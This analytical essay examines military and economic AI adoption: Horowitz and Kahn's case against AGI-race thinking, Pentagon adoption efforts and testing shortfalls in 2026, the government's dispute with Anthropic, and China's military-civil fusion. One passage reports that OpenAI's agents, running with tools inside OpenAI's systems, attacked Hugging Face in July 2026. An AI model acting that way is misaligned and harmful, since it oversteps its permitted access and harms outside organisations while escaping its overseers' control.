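In RAND's crisis exercises, AI jumps ahead of a government that has barely adapted. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think Washington worries too much about such a jump and too little about using the AI it already has. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on emerging military technology in the Biden administration's Defense Department, and Kahn researches military AI at Georgetown University. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025, they argue that the United States could keep building the world's most impressive models and still fall behind countries that use AI better.

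### A race without a finish line

Horowitz and Kahn first set out the case for rushing towards AGI. An AGI system might improve itself in several ways at once and soon surpass people. The country that owned it would gain money, scientific discoveries and military power, and could use them to shut out its rivals. If second place is worth nothing, a government should put almost everything into coming first.

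Horowitz and Kahn reject this picture for several reasons. Researchers don't agree on what AGI is, so nobody can say where the race ends. AI is a broad family of technologies, and they expect it to advance step by step, as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. Even a transformative model would change little until people and organisations adopted it. They therefore expect competition with China to last a generation.

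The evidence for this argument is partly historical. Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electricity, Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799, and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes didn't get power outlets until many years later. No single company or country captured the benefits. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose advantage was its production methods.

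The engine is a better example than electricity. Counting from Franklin exaggerates the delay for electricity, because for most of that time households had nothing to adopt. Edison's first central power station, which opened in 1882, is a fairer starting point, and it still leaves the lag of nearly 40 years that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

Horowitz and Kahn's evidence about AI itself has held up poorly. They wrote just after the release of GPT-5, which looked to them like an ordinary advance, and they listed weaknesses such as shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory. METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has since roughly doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They tell readers that disappointment with GPT-5 is not a good reason to join their side, because their case doesn't depend on models being weak.

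Horowitz and Kahn also cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilots never reach production. These figures are hard to interpret because a firm that can try ten tools cheaply will abandon most of them even if adoption is going well. Horowitz and Kahn also give no failure rates for earlier kinds of software for comparison.

They recommend that the government train its employees to use AI, modernise its computers and data, and probably spend billions of dollars on procurement over the next few years, especially for the Pentagon. They expect the government's example to encourage private companies. They point to China, whose AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread adoption within particular industries by 2027. They object to pursuing AGI at the expense of using what already works, but they don't want to abandon AGI research, and they note that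 investment in chips and electricity helps both research and adoption.

In ChinaTalk's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz bets that armed forces are underestimating how quickly AI will improve. But he thinks bureaucracy and budgets could keep an air force from fielding more autonomous combat aircraft before 2040, even if it had good enough software. He helped to drive Replicator, a Pentagon programme for cheap autonomous systems. The programme needed more than 40 briefings to Congress to redirect about 0.05% of the defence budget.

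### Why inventors can lose their lead

Horowitz had developed a general explanation for such delays in his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to his adoption-capacity theory, an armed force needs enough money and enough organisational flexibility to adopt an innovation. How much money it needs depends on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. He judges flexibility by how much a force experiments, how old it is and how narrowly it defines its main task. Older organisations tend to have more people who can block a change, and a force that defines itself by one way of fighting has trouble giving it up.

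The theory predicts that rich powers will adopt an innovation first and extend their lead if it is expensive but fits existing routines. If the innovation is cheap but requires a force to reorganise, a newcomer may overtake them because it has less to dismantle.

The aircraft carrier shows how much organisation matters. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. But for most of the next two decades, the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft, and British admirals thought of carriers mainly as support for battleships. Japan and the United States did more to develop carriers as an independent striking force. In November 1940, Britain attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto with 21 aircraft from a single carrier. Thirteen months later, Japan sent six carriers and about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor. Organisation doesn't explain the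 whole difference, since Britain was already at war and had to spread its carriers across several seas.

Private companies pay for most AI development, so an army can buy a capable model fairly cheaply but may have to reorganise before it benefits much. Horowitz's reasoning implies that this combination threatens an established military power such as the United States. The ideas behind AI also spread quickly. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, other Chinese laboratories built on DeepSeek's innovations within months. The institute argues that if nobody can monopolise the algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the infrastructure and skilled people to use them.

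The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar argument to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks the larger gains come from general-purpose technologies, which take decades to raise productivity across many industries. In his account, the country that spreads such a technology most widely benefits most, even if others invented it. An older explanation holds that a rising power dominates a new industry early and turns the profits into strength. Ding credits much of a country's success in spreading a technology to education that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt it to new uses.

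One of Ding's cases is the competition between the industrial powers from 1870 to 1914. German companies dominated synthetic dyes, a leading industry, and American science was behind Europe's. Yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used to make products as different as sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment. American mechanical engineers also agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws, which helped techniques spread between industries.

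The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials, so its engineers may deserve less credit than Ding gives them. A more important limit is that his mechanism takes decades. It is a good guide to competition over AI if Horowitz and Kahn are right about a long race, but it isn't evidence that the race will be long. If automated research produced superintelligence within two years, as in AI 2027, the gains from training engineers would come too late to matter.

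### Where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor find the longest delays between invention and adoption where a mistake can do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these systems relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the transformer design of today's language models.

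Their main explanation is that complex models are hard to test. The health-software company Epic developed a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. After such a failure, a hospital has good reason to insist on a long trial before trusting the next tool. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add their own requirements.

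The age of the techniques on the list is weaker evidence that adoption matters more than invention than the failure of Epic's sepsis tool is. Newer models may be no better at predicting what a person will do, in which case the organisations lost little by keeping the old ones. Epic's tool failed because of a different problem, which a more capable model would not automatically fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities and has dynamics of its own. Security analysts therefore need separate evidence before they apply its conclusions to armed forces. An army might shorten its tests under the pressure of war or lengthen them to avoid killing its own soldiers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that American forces still use AI mainly for narrow tasks, such as processing data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. AI has greatly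 increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran but has not brought strategic success.

### What firms and programmers have done so far

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of businesses about their use of AI. In late 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function. Earlier surveys had asked only about its use in producing goods or services. By this broader measure, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*, reported these figures in August 2026.

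If adoption kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031, although adoption rarely follows a straight line. The survey gives a shop with two employees the same weight as a company with 100,000. It also counts a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or only tried it for a few emails. The figure could therefore understate how many people work with AI and overstate how much their firms have changed.

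Software development should be one of the easiest places for AI to have an effect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity*. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

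That pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's stages. AI speeds up the writing of code, but somebody still has to check it, decide that it's ready and persuade people to use it. Human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic too. But coding activity is a poor measure of useful work, because AI may write longer code or make changes a person wouldn't have bothered with. The 30% increase in releases is a better measure of the benefit, and is still large.

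Doctors show the same difference between using AI and relying on it. In an American Medical Association survey, most said they used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The models available then were much weaker than today's, so the survey can't show how quickly doctors would adopt a tool that was reliably better at diagnosis than they were.

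### Whether AI can install itself

The technologies in these historical cases could not help with their own adoption. People had to redesign factories for the dynamo and write naval doctrine for the aircraft carrier, whereas AI can write the code that connects it to an old database, train staff and prepare the paperwork for its own purchase. Horowitz and Kahn themselves suggest using AI for acquisition paperwork and expect it to help large bureaucracies get past regulatory hurdles. If that works, adoption could speed up as it proceeds, and past lags of several decades would be a poor guide to how long AI will take. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

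Drones in Ukraine show how AI can make a weapon easier to adopt. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, says in the ChinaTalk interview that an average pilot might hit the target 15–20% of the time. When AI guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, the hit rate rises above 80%, and the pilot needs only about 30 minutes of training. In Horowitz's terms, the software reduces the weapon's organisational demands. But Joshi also explains that Ukraine can make drones quickly because it was able to drop many safety and other rules in wartime, and it still depends on Chinese parts that American law bars from US military drones.

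Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the slowest steps are outside the technology. Air traffic control still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. A better model cannot by itself make the organisations involved agree on a replacement. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace. AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, which leaves the bottleneck in place.

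These are good reasons to expect delay when people have to agree or a law has to change. They are less convincing for a private company whose owner can decide to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Claude plays a leading role in about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. That is well short of recursive self-improvement, but the share has grown quickly.

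### What ChatGPT's growth shows

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor think a popular chart comparing this with the slower early growth of other online services is misleading. Facebook and Instagram were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix required a subscription. Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT by drawing on Instagram's existing users, but it was a disappointment. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that ChatGPT took another year to reach 200 million users.

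That last point looks weaker now. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so its early growth was more than a burst of curiosity.

Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence about how people use AI. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning, or "thinking", models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began switching users to a thinking model automatically, and use rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a success for product design, which is part of their account. But it also shows that some delays can end suddenly. Hundreds of millions of people did not have to learn when to choose a thinking model once OpenAI had automated the choice.

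### When a few users are enough

Nearly four fifths of American firms don't use AI, but that makes little difference to an intelligence agency, which needs only one capable team to break into a rival's network. Techdirt, citing ProPublica's reporting, describes how Microsoft used Claude Mythos Preview to search its own software for security flaws. In April 2026 alone, the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, a widely used document-sharing program. It found bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. An attacker with a similar model could look for the same flaws.

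Horowitz warns in the ChinaTalk interview against believing in "magic cyber weapons" that can open any network at will. His example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, which was an enormous success but very hard to achieve. He spoke before Mythos appeared, so he could not account for how quickly it finds flaws. But a flaw only gives an attacker a way in. The attacker must still avoid detection, find the right machine and cause damage that matters, and some of that work depends on knowing the target.

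OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without any customer having to adopt them. This is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect society to have many chances to limit the risks during deployment. They could answer that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents when it let them run with tools inside its own systems. But a company can deploy agents in that sense before any outside institution knows about it, which removes most of society's chances to limit the risks.

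Defence still depends on wide adoption. A patch protects only the organisations that install it, so faster discovery of flaws leaves slow institutions more exposed. Horowitz and Kahn's advice to modernise government computers therefore makes sense even if they are wrong to expect a long race. *AI is not normal technology* also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for a reason they would reject. In its view, AI is so unlike earlier technologies that the West cannot safely slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

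## The Pentagon's 2026 drive to adopt frontier models

Horowitz and Kahn wanted Washington to make faster use of the AI it already had. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered this at his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He had the President's backing and money from Congress, so the Pentagon is a good test of which delays leaders can remove when they try. By autumn, more than a million of its staff had used frontier models for office work. But the department had few people to test the models, and it had taken more than seven months to stop using one of them, Anthropic's Claude.

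### From release to routine use

Suppose an Army planning staff wants to run a newly released AI model on a classified network. The staff first needs money, and the armed services start planning each budget about two years before the US financial year begins on 1 October. If Congress doesn't pass the budget on time, a stopgap law usually holds spending at the previous year's level and blocks new programmes.

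The staff can skip much of this if an existing contract covers the model. In 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). New contracts are harder, partly because the department has too few purchasing officers who can write usage-based rather than fixed-price contracts.

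That shortage is one of several that Kane and Chaudhry described in War on the Rocks in August 2026. They also estimated that an engineer needs most of a year to get a security clearance. The computing facility needs accreditation, an official finding that it can protect the data it holds. The software needs an authority to operate, the security approval required to run on a government network.

Someone has to measure how often the model is wrong on the staff's own tasks, and planners have to learn to recognise fluent answers that the model has made up. The Pentagon could test older military AI once because it did one task and stayed the same, but a general model that changes every few months needs repeated testing.

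| Stage | Usual duration | Does the next model have to repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About two years from first plans to money | Not if existing funds can pay for it |
| Contract | Varies widely | Not if the contract includes later models |
| Security clearance | Most of a year | Only for new staff |
| Accreditation of a computing facility | 6–18 months, or over two years if classified or complex | Only for new or altered facilities |
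| Authority to operate | 12–18 months | Depends on what the approval covers |
| Testing | No standard length | Yes |
| Operator training | No standard length | In part |

Theclearance, accreditation and authority figures are ranges from an opinion article, so they are only a rough guide. If a clearance takes ten months and the three steps happen one after another, they take 28 to 46 months in total. If they all run at once, the wait is as long as the slowest step, which is 12 to 18 months at an ordinary facility. Much of the time goes into preparing for the first model. A successor can arrive much sooner once the engineers have their clearances and the data centre has its accreditation.

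Congress has tried to shorten the authority-to-operate process by writing two reforms into law. Continuous authorisation replaces a single large review with constant monitoring, and reciprocity lets one armed service accept another's approval. Kane and Chaudhry think reciprocity is still largely an aspiration.

### The January strategy and the June memorandum

The Department of War (2026) set out its plan in a six-page AI strategy, which Hegseth signed on 9 January. He told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI, to arrange deliveries with vendors so that it could deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The ability to do this was to be a main criterion for buying models.

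Hegseth asks for a schedule that makes deployment within 30 days possible, but he does not order the military to deploy every new model. The 30 days also begin only when a model is publicly released, so a company that keeps its best model for its own research, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, could leave the armed forces far behind without breaking the rule.

The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly under the department's research and engineering chief. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute, and can do so in one meeting. It can also refer other problems upwards for an immediate decision, but it can't change laws or supply engineers the department lacks. Hegseth said in a speech that the department would treat barriers in approvals, testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to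 Efficient AI Development*.

Hegseth also chose seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Users were to give the first demonstrations within six months, by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed this deadline and has not commented on the projects' status. Because progress reports go to senior officials and not to the public, outsiders cannot tell whether the projects are weeks or years late.

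On 5 June President Trump added an order that covered the intelligence agencies as well, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), usually called Memorandum 11. In it, he told agencies to give national-security staff the most advanced models "without delay". They had 120 days, until 3 October, to produce a training curriculum and standard methods for testing AI, and to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly take on new models from several vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the order as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

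Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that rule comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text. Their complaint about testing is better founded. Trump told the defence secretary, acting through the National Security Agency, and the intelligence chief to write test methods, but he did not name an office to carry out the tests. The memorandum also provides no new money, and several of its tasks depend on what Congress agrees to fund.

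### How far behind a waiting model falls

How far the military falls behind by waiting depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its capabilities index was rising by about 14 points a year; its earlier estimate was about 15. If a model was the best available when the company released it, multiplying these rates by the time between release and first military use gives its distance behind the frontier when that use begins.

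| Time from release to use | Points behind at 14 a year | Points behind at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 14 | 15 |
| 18 months | 21 | 22.5 |

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model also falls further behind while it is in use. If officials started work on a successor only when the first model entered service, and again took 12 months, the first model would be 28 to 30 points behind when its replacement arrived.

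This calculation assumes that every model needs its own approval. If the authority to operate covers a platform, such as a secure cloud service, officials can add a new model to it after a much shorter check. The long wait then applies to the platform and the first model on it. Even an approved model that arrives within 30 days may go unused while the staff works out what to do with it.

The index measures general ability, which matters more for some jobs than for others. Another 15 points would add little to a model that already summarises supply reports well, but might greatly improve one that looks for security flaws. In a conflict, how far a military's model trails the frontier also matters less than how it compares with the model the enemy has in service, which may have waited for approval too.

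If AI improved twice as fast, the same 12-to-18-month wait would leave a model 28 to 45 points behind the frontier. Slow approval would therefore hurt the armed forces far more during an intelligence explosion.

### Fast adoption in the office

The clearest success so far is GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that the site had grown from 80,000 users that month to 1.5 million in June 2026. That is more than 40% of a workforce of about 3.5 million. Reaching that share in six months is very quick for an organisation of that size, although the figure does not show how often people use the site or for what.

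Michael said AI could draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time (Fortune, 2026). The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. Saving 195 hours on each would free roughly 273,000 hours, or a year's work for about 135 people. That would be a useful but tiny gain for a department with millions of staff.

Under Hegseth's strategy, an "AI-first" force has to do more than use AI. It has to redesign its work as if today's AI had existed when the force first developed its methods. User counts can't show whether this redesign has begun, and it is the kind of slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in factories after electrification.

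### Speed or testing first

Hegseth argues for speed because he expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that fielding a model that sometimes misbehaves is better than fielding one too late. He also expects the armed forces to learn by using AI, with operators reporting problems within days and developers sending out corrections. Long approval carries its own safety risk, because a model that passed a careful test 18 months ago may make more mistakes than an untested new one. But Hegseth does not estimate the risks of delay or imperfect alignment, and how they compare is probably very different for drafting a report than for choosing a target.

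Kane and Chaudhry support removing unnecessary rules but argue that the Pentagon now lacks the capacity to test what it buys. A language model can produce a confident recommendation with exact coordinates, which tempts operators to trust it too much. If nobody has worked out where the model fails, operators may instead lose confidence after a few bad answers and stop using it. On this view, better testing would speed up adoption because commanders use systems that have passed tests they trust.

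Kane and Chaudhry illustrate the problem with Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for sorting intelligence and finding targets. In 2024 it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old and are little help in judging the language models that Maven has since added. Still, Kane and Chaudhry know of no more recent public test, even though US forces have relied on Maven to choose targets in Iran.

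In May 2025, Hegseth made independent testing harder by cutting the Pentagon office that checks how weapons perform in realistic conditions. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, he reduced its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and expected the changes to save $300 million a year. Staffing has partly recovered, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warns that the testing office will struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continues.

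A GAO report of 14 October 2026 found similar problems in the division responsible for the ethical and reliable use of AI. Only three of its ten authorised posts were filled in February, and officials did not expect to fill the others. As of April, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

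GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, out of more than 300. Six had identified risks in using their project in real operations. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten selected projects cannot represent all 300, and some were at an early stage, when nobody may have decided on monitoring yet. The principles are also nonbinding guidance.

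GAO agrees with Kane and Chaudhry that responsible practices make adoption faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO's evidence is that during the council's long break, four parts of the department had problems that joint discussion could have eased. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since nobody has compared how quickly units adopt tested and untested systems. The growth of GenAI.mil suggests that people will adopt AI without waiting for much evidence when an error would do them little harm. The argument for testing first is stronger for targeting, because the first serious error may kill someone.

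A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026 is meant to get the Pentagon more information without delaying deployment. Large AI contractors would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours and important flaws in their models within seven days. Vincent reports that they would also have to certify every 90 days that their earlier disclosures to the Pentagon were still accurate. This would help officials notice problems sooner, but they would still need staff who could judge the reports.

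### The dispute with Anthropic

Few scenarios included the possibility that the US government might ban one of its own leading AI companies. In AI 2027 and RAND's The New '90s, the government and the leading companies work closely together instead.

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it held one of the $200 million contracts. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January strategy ruled out such limits by requiring that, within 180 days, every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic would not agree, and on 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove it from the government's supply chain.

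On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and two courts later reached opposite results, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. In August a federal judge in California rejected the first designation. She found that the law behind it, which deals with sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

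On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case refers to the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that, whatever its motives, Anthropic manipulated its product when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

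The department found it harder to remove the software than to win in court. Hegseth had given it six months, until the end of August. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 11 September the department still had to move classified work to other models. In October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, people familiar with the matter said that staff had used Claude until the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran.

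Lauren Kahn, Horowitz's co-author, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are not plug-and-play. Claude was part of Maven, which the software company Palantir runs, and was difficult to remove. Technical difficulty may not account for all seven months, however. Hegseth set his deadline the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, and commanders may have been reluctant to change a working tool during a war. The Pentagon has not explained the delay.

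Even so, the episode suggests that the 30-day rule will be hard to meet. Hegseth's strategy called for systems with parts the department could swap as quickly as commercial companies do. The department still needed more than seven months to remove one model, despite an order from the top and a fixed deadline. Adding a model is probably easier than replacing one, but a military that only adds models will depend on more and more suppliers.

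Contracting itself was fast. On 1 May, nine weeks after the break, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. A commentary on Federal News Network welcomes the agreements as protection against dependence on any single vendor. Toh and Mullins (2026) are more critical in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, because the military still rents its AI from a few companies and may not have found an adequate replacement for Claude.

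The same conflict could happen again with another supplier. In Memorandum 11, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy. That policy includes the demand that no company be able to stop the government from using a system the government depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Seventeen former national-security officials have argued in a court filing that such punishment would discourage AI companies from building in safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They want the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration asked the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

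The dispute did not noticeably slow Anthropic's research. METR estimates a doubled pace for October 2026, the month the Pentagon finished removing the company's models. The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, which is little compared with the revenues of the leading AI companies.

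## Whether military-civil fusion lets China adopt AI faster

The Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its contract terms. Some writers in American military journals think Beijing can avoid this problem through military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, firms and staff between its civilian economy and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Farrow, in *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, argues that the policy lets Beijing "rapidly and efficiently" turn investment in technology into military applications. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, describes it as a whole-of-society approach that has already sped up the PLA's modernisation.

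The claim is that China will turn a given AI capability into military and economic power sooner than the United States because the party-state can direct firms, data and staff. RAND's Authoritarian Advantage future includes a similar assumption.

The claim has three parts, and each needs its own evidence. Beijing must be able to compel a company to hand over what it has. Civilian technology must then reach the PLA and become part of its routine work, which even unlimited power over companies wouldn't guarantee. And AI must spread through ordinary Chinese firms, because most of the economic gain would come from them.

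### How the policy works

Chinese leaders have been trying to connect the civilian and military economies for almost half a century. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged the state-owned companies that supplied the military to also make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made it a national strategy under a central commission. Xi is more interested in the flow from civilian companies to the PLA, because China's commercial technology firms are much more dynamic than its arms makers.

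A private company can enter this system by bidding for a contract. Since 2015 the PLA has put more of its tenders on public platforms, where companies with the right licences and secrecy arrangements can compete. The first contract is often small, but *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains that it can lead to unpublished contracts, which the PLA offers by invitation or to a single supplier. These may pay better than civilian work, and registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and gain some prestige.

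Other companies enter military-civil fusion through investors. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), counted more than 35 funds that the state and its partners had set up since 2015 to invest in fusion, with over $68.5 billion in planned funding. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, also created a small group in Shenzhen to find commercial technology for military use, much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does.

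Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article from *The Diplomat*, argues that Beijing dropped the phrase because it had become an irritant in relations with Washington, but kept the strategy. In *Back to the Future*, Cheung (2025) describes a newer policy called National Strategic Integration, which aims for a deeply integrated civil-military system across much of the economy. He calls it opaque and still in its infancy, so there are few results to judge it by.

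### What the state can compel

Kania and Laskai wrote to correct beliefs then common in Washington, including the belief that Chinese law obliges companies to take part in fusion. They replied that the party-state can make a company hand over its technology without such a law, but that the policy seemed to work more through incentives than coercion. The claim is therefore probably right about the state's power over companies. It is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company publicly refusing its own military's terms and then winning in court, as Anthropic did in California.

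An army that has obtained a model must still connect it to its own systems, as happened with Claude and Maven. This takes engineers who understand both, so a government cannot do it just by confiscating software. Kania and Laskai argue more generally that coercion cannot create the network of companies, laboratories and military users that fusion needs.

They also denied that fusion had given China a decisive advantage. They thought it was still mostly an aspiration, and that Xi gave it so much attention because progress had been slow. The state-owned arms makers kept their monopolies, while private companies struggled with licences and secrecy rules and could often earn more from commercial work. Some of the investment funds may have overstated how much money they had raised. Chinese experts regarded the United States as the country with the highest level of fusion.

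That study is now more than five years old, and Kania's emphasis changed soon afterwards. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission that fusion was an important part of Beijing's strategy and might have a particularly large effect in fields such as AI and robotics. Contract records can show whether private companies have won military work.

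### What the PLA bought, and from whom

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They checked some of the models' work by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The researchers focused on the 338 that won two or more, and sorted them by the ownership they report on their websites.

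| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more contracts | Total value of contracts with a known price | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. But state-owned enterprises received about 63% of the money in the table. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with old defence ties. The top supplier, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts, including those won by its subsidiaries.

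Newcomers won 61% of the contracts on which the notices list them as bidders, nearly as high a share as the 63% for state-owned enterprises. The comparison is incomplete because each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders and leaves out companies that gave up before bidding.

Some of the newcomers do serious military work. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden is one of the first companies outside the state sector known to have supplied the PLA with a complete military system. But the sectors overlap. Tengden's founder had been a senior engineer at a state aircraft institute, and two regional governments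 invested in the company.

These results make it hard to argue that the PLA is still cut off from commercial technology, at least for smaller purchases. McFaul and colleagues leave open whether fusion policy led to this access. China's technology sector was growing so quickly in these years that many of its companies might have started selling to the military anyway.

The records are much less useful for judging speed. A notice gives the date of a purchase, but not when or whether a unit began to rely on what it bought. Contracts with a known price average about $256,000, which might pay for a prototype or a simulator but not for equipping an army. McFaul and colleagues also define AI broadly enough to include virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems, so most of these purchases may not involve anything like a frontier model.

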